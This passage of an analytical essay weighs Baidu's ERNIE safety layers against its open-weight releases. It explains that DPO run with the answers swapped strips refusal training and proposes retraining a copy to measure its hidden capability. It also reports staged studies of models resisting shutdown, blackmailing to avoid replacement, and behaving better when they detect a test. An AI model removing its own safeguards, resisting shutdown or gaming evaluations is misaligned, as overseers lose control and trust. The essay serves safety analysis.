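| Training on approved answers and refusals | Present | Present until someone retrains the model | Absent |
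| Prepared answers and keyword rules | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Classifying and rewriting prompts | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Filtering answers | Present | Absent | Absent |

The table is based on the assumption that Baidu applies all five to ERNIE, which the white paper doesn't prove. Account limits also don't apply to someone who runs a model at home, since they don't need an account.

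Removing dangerous material from the training data is the longest-lasting defense, because a model can't easily work out facts missing from that data. But a user can supply those facts in the prompt or train the model on them. It is also unclear how much dangerous material Baidu removes. ITHome's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* reports that Baidu used models to filter web pages for quality before training Flash Base. A well-written manual on toxins could pass a filter that checks only for quality.

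A *base model* is a model as it stands at the end of pre-training, when it has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as on an exam paper. It will usually answer if the user first shows it a few questions with their answers. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the company took these weights before any "mid- or post-training", so the model has had no refusal training. It may still refuse occasionally, because the web contains many refusals written by chatbots.

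### How training adds a refusal and removes it

Developers use the same methods to teach a model refusals as they do to teach it politeness or tidy code. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), describes three of these methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a small set of questions with safe answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe. In the third method, the model writes several answers to each question and is rewarded for the ones that score best.

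Novita AI, a company that hosts ERNIE 4.5 for other developers, lists the first two among Baidu's methods for that model, along with a preference method of Baidu's own. The standard DPO loss for one pair is

*loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])*

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. *π* is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, *π₀* is that probability before this training, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how much the difference counts. Suppose *a* refuses to explain how to make a poison and *b* explains it. At the start, *π* and *π₀* are equal, so the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the refusal eight times as likely and the explanation one-eighth as likely, and *β* is 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.12.

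Someone who has the weights can run the same training with *a* and *b* swapped, which makes the refusal less likely, without knowing how Baidu trained the model. Baidu supplied the ERNIEKit training toolkit with the 4.5 models, and ITHome links to a fine-tuning example for Flash Base. Most people use such tools for harmless reasons. For example, a poison-control center might want a model that answers questions about overdoses.

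Novita AI's list doesn't show which subjects ERNIE 4.5 learned to refuse. The listed methods work with any pairs of answers, so Baidu could have used them to teach caution about toxins or politics, or only a clearer writing style.

Some people lack the hardware to run the large ERNIE models. Baidu recommends sixteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for its largest ERNIE 4.5 model, which has 424 billion parameters, according to the model's information page, *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*. Novita AI says that heavy compression can fit a large ERNIE 4.5 model on a single processor with 141 gigabytes. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 280 billion parameters, which take up about 280 gigabytes at one byte each. It runs quickly because it uses only 14 billion of them for each piece of text, but the machine has to keep them all in memory because the next piece may need different ones.

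A university, a company or a criminal group that rents processors could therefore run a large ERNIE model without Baidu's filters. People who can't afford to rent processors can use a host such as Novita AI, which may or may not add its own filters. The smallest ERNIE 4.5 model, with 0.3 billion parameters, fits on an ordinary laptop but stores far less knowledge.

### Two licenses for ERNIE 5.5 Flash

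Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 0.3B PT* (2025) confirms that the license permits commercial use. Anyone who redistributes the files must include the license and keep certain notices, but Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict how the model is used. It also covers base models, including the one with 424 billion parameters.

Reports conflict on the license for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. ITHome's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* says that Baidu released Preview under Apache 2.0 on 24 November and had earlier released Base under the same license. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) says that Apache 2.0 covers only Preview and that Base has separate terms. TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), an entry in a software directory, names those terms as the "ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License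 Agreement v1.0". TechNode is probably right, since the directory names a specific document. If so, Baidu published the two sets of weights under different licenses and did not change its license between 5 and 24 November.

| Release | Training | License |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5, June 2025 | Base and chat models | Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1, 2026 | Chat models | No weights at launch |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, 5 November 2026 | Pre-training only | Baidu's own |
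| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, 24 November 2026 | Unfinished post-training | Apache 2.0 |

The license for Base reportedly excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea and includes an acceptable-use policy. The reasons for these terms seem more likely to be commercial and legal than safety-related. A competitor can build its own product on a base model, and a company that excludes a region may be trying to avoid that region's laws. Safety could also be a reason for stricter terms, since Base has had no refusal training, but Baidu had released ERNIE 4.5 models without such training under Apache 2.0 a year earlier.

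Preview's availability under Apache 2.0 also weakens any protection Base's stricter license might give. Preview has the same architecture as Base and more training, and a developer in Germany can use it without agreeing to Baidu's terms for Base. That developer can also train Preview to stop refusing requests, though the result won't be identical to Base.

A use policy is aimed at customers who might break the contract. It mainly protects Baidu, which can withdraw permission or sue, and it counts as having failed when Baidu learns of a forbidden use. A company with a legal department will probably comply, but a criminal who has the model files on a private machine can ignore the policy, and Baidu is unlikely to find out. Under Apache 2.0, someone who uses the model for fraud can comply with the license by leaving the notices in place, even though the fraud is a crime.

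### What Baidu measured before release

Baidu compared Flash Base with three other Chinese base models on 30 benchmarks. According to ITHome, the benchmarks fall into seven groups: general ability, knowledge, science, reasoning, languages, code and long documents. None of these groups concerns safety, nor do any of the seven headings on Baidu's release page.

Leaving out refusal tests is reasonable, since a base model hasn't learned to refuse. That reason doesn't apply to tests of dangerous abilities. A tester can give a base model example questions and answers to find out whether it has useful knowledge about growing a virus. Such a test is more important for a base model than for a chatbot, because a base model has no refusals or filters to keep that knowledge from the user.

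ITHome reports that Preview scored 61.9 on AutomationBench, which tests agents on business tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.0. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Preview scored 46.5 against 63.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Command-line skill is useful to both system administrators and intruders. These scores don't show that Preview can carry out a serious attack, but it is close enough to the leading models that its developer should check.

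Baidu describes ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview as an intermediate version that may have weaknesses because its training is incomplete, according to ITHome's *百度文心发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview 模型，11 月 25 日前开源权重*. The company plans to watch how people use it and improve the final version. This approach works for problems like bad code or clumsy writing, but if Preview turns out to give dangerous advice, people who want that advice can keep using Preview instead of updating.

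Baidu keeps all its filters around its closed models, ERNIE 5.0 and ERNIE 5.1, so outsiders cannot test how the models behave without them. Baidu launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026 with no technical report or detailed documentation, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. For ERNIE 5.1, The Decoder describes a four-stage training process with specialist models for code, logic and agent tasks.

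The 5.5 releases would let outsiders measure how much each layer of protection adds. Baidu recommends Flash Base as a baseline for measuring the effect of further training. Preview has been available through Baidu's cloud platform, Qianfan, and, since 24 November, as a download. A researcher could send the same 100 dangerous requests to Flash Base, to a downloaded copy of Preview, and to Preview on Qianfan. If they refused 5, 60 and 90 of the requests respectively, post-training would account for 55 of the refusals on Qianfan and Baidu's filters for another 30.

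These numbers are invented. The test is also complicated because Base would need example answers to respond like a chatbot, and Baidu may run a slightly different version of Preview on its own servers.

### The 2024 safety commitments

Chinese companies have made promises about frontier risk outside their product documents. In December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, drafted the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) and published them through China's AI Industry Alliance. CAICT counted 22 signatories by the time of its 2026 report. In July 2025, 18 companies described what they had done in six areas:

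- risk management
- model security
- data security
- infrastructure security
- transparency
- research on frontier safety

CAICT gives these totals in its overview of the industry without naming the companies. It thanks Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and others for supporting the report. Baidu may well have signed the commitments, but this acknowledgment doesn't show that it did.

Signing would commit Baidu to little beyond what it already sells. Its white paper and AI Realm cover model, data and infrastructure security. The last area, research on frontier safety, is new, but a company can do that research without testing any of its own models before release. CAICT contrasts this, perhaps unintentionally, with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British government's AI safety institute published in May 2024. Those include a promise to complete specified tests before release, and 20 developers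 had signed them by September 2025.

CAICT's examples of testing show the same difference. The Chinese alliance runs a safety benchmark that covers content, data and ethics. CAICT's examples of testing whether a model has crossed a dangerous level of ability come from American organizations, such as the research group METR and its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAICT also advises companies to decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept, again citing OpenAI as its example. Neither Hao's development cycle nor the 2023 white paper set such a limit for any kind of risk.

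Chinese policy on frontier risk has moved in two directions. CAICT led work on a further framework of voluntary commitments, presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, which calls for preventing frontier risks. Four months later, the new national standard for generative AI, which regulators use to examine chatbots, took effect without TC260's earlier clause on models that deceive people or copy themselves.

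In September 2024, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a statement in Venice calling for countries to work together against catastrophic risks from AI. Zhang was Baidu's president in 2018, when he worried about tape on stop signs, but he had left the company by the time he signed, so his signature is not evidence of Baidu's view.

### The case for a security approach

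A defender of Baidu Security could start with the problems companies already face when they run open models. CAICT cites Ollama, a popular program for running DeepSeek's models on one's own machine. By default, it opened a network port without requiring a login, so outsiders could steal data, feed the model false information or disable the service. An engineer can check for this in a minute and fix it the same day. By contrast, CAICT concedes that companies can hardly calculate the probability of AI being used in biological or chemical weapons.

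Security testers also know how to get past a model's refusals, which frontier testing requires. The Blue Team does this routinely. When a model refuses to help with malware, the tester has measured its willingness to help but not its ability. In X-Lab's old field, defenses that withstood their inventors' attacks were broken by people who designed attacks specifically for them. A tester with that experience would count Preview's refusals, then retrain a copy and see how many examples it took to eliminate them.

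The approach also covers some failures that involve no attacker. A travel assistant that can read only the current customer's booking can't reveal anyone else's, whether a stranger tricked it, it made a mistake, or it was pursuing some aim of its own. The engineer can set that permission without knowing what goals the model might have. CAICT warns that anyone could now attack a model using plain language and that attacking a model has become easier than defending it, which gives a company good reason to spend its limited money on flaws it can find.

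### Harms without an intruder

Permissions only help someone who controls the system around the model, and anyone who downloads ERNIE controls that whole system. If someone runs Flash Base at home and gets useful help with a toxin, they may have violated a license, but they haven't broken into anything, stolen a file or exceeded a permission. Baidu would still pass every test that Gao described, because its own systems are intact. The danger comes from the knowledge contained in the model, which Baidu could only have addressed before it published the weights.

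CAICT recognizes a version of this problem, describing the harms of open-source AI as a matter of long, complicated supply chains where simple safeguards added at the end are hard to apply. A company that builds on someone else's open model can add a guardrail or its own reference documents, but it can't correct faults inside the model. Baidu's guard products can't correct those faults either, and they take effect only where people choose to install them.

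Models that act against instructions are even harder to fit into a security test. CAICT cites research by the group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, even when instructed to allow it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of trials of a scenario where it faced replacement. No outsider asked for this behavior. But the situations were staged and left the models few other ways to act, and both models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often similar behavior occurs in ordinary use.

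CAICT also reports that some models with strong reasoning or a memory behave more safely when they recognize that they are being tested. A model could therefore avoid the bad answers that Baidu's automatic tests look for and the unauthorized actions that Gao's look for, making the results unreliable. CAICT lists three possible remedies: misleading the model about whether it is in a test, hiding dangerous opportunities in routine tasks, and monitoring its written reasoning as well as its answers. The second is a honeypot, a decoy that security defenders normally set up to catch intruders but would here use on their own product.

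CAICT also doubts that companies can manage AI risks with the systems they built for information, network and data security. It observes that large companies usually assign AI safety to one business department, although the work involves engineers, researchers and lawyers in many others, and that a small department has trouble getting a large company to act. Nobody outside Baidu knows whether Baidu Security can stop the ERNIE team from publishing a model.

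The defender has the better argument about ERNIE on Baidu's own servers, where a wrong permission can do harm today and Baidu can fix it. But every fix the defender proposes assumes that Baidu still controls the system, so the critic has the stronger argument about open weights. The Blue Team's skills would be just as useful for open-weight models, but only if someone uses them before release to test what the model can do without its refusals, and only if Baidu is prepared to withhold the weights if the model proves too dangerous to release.
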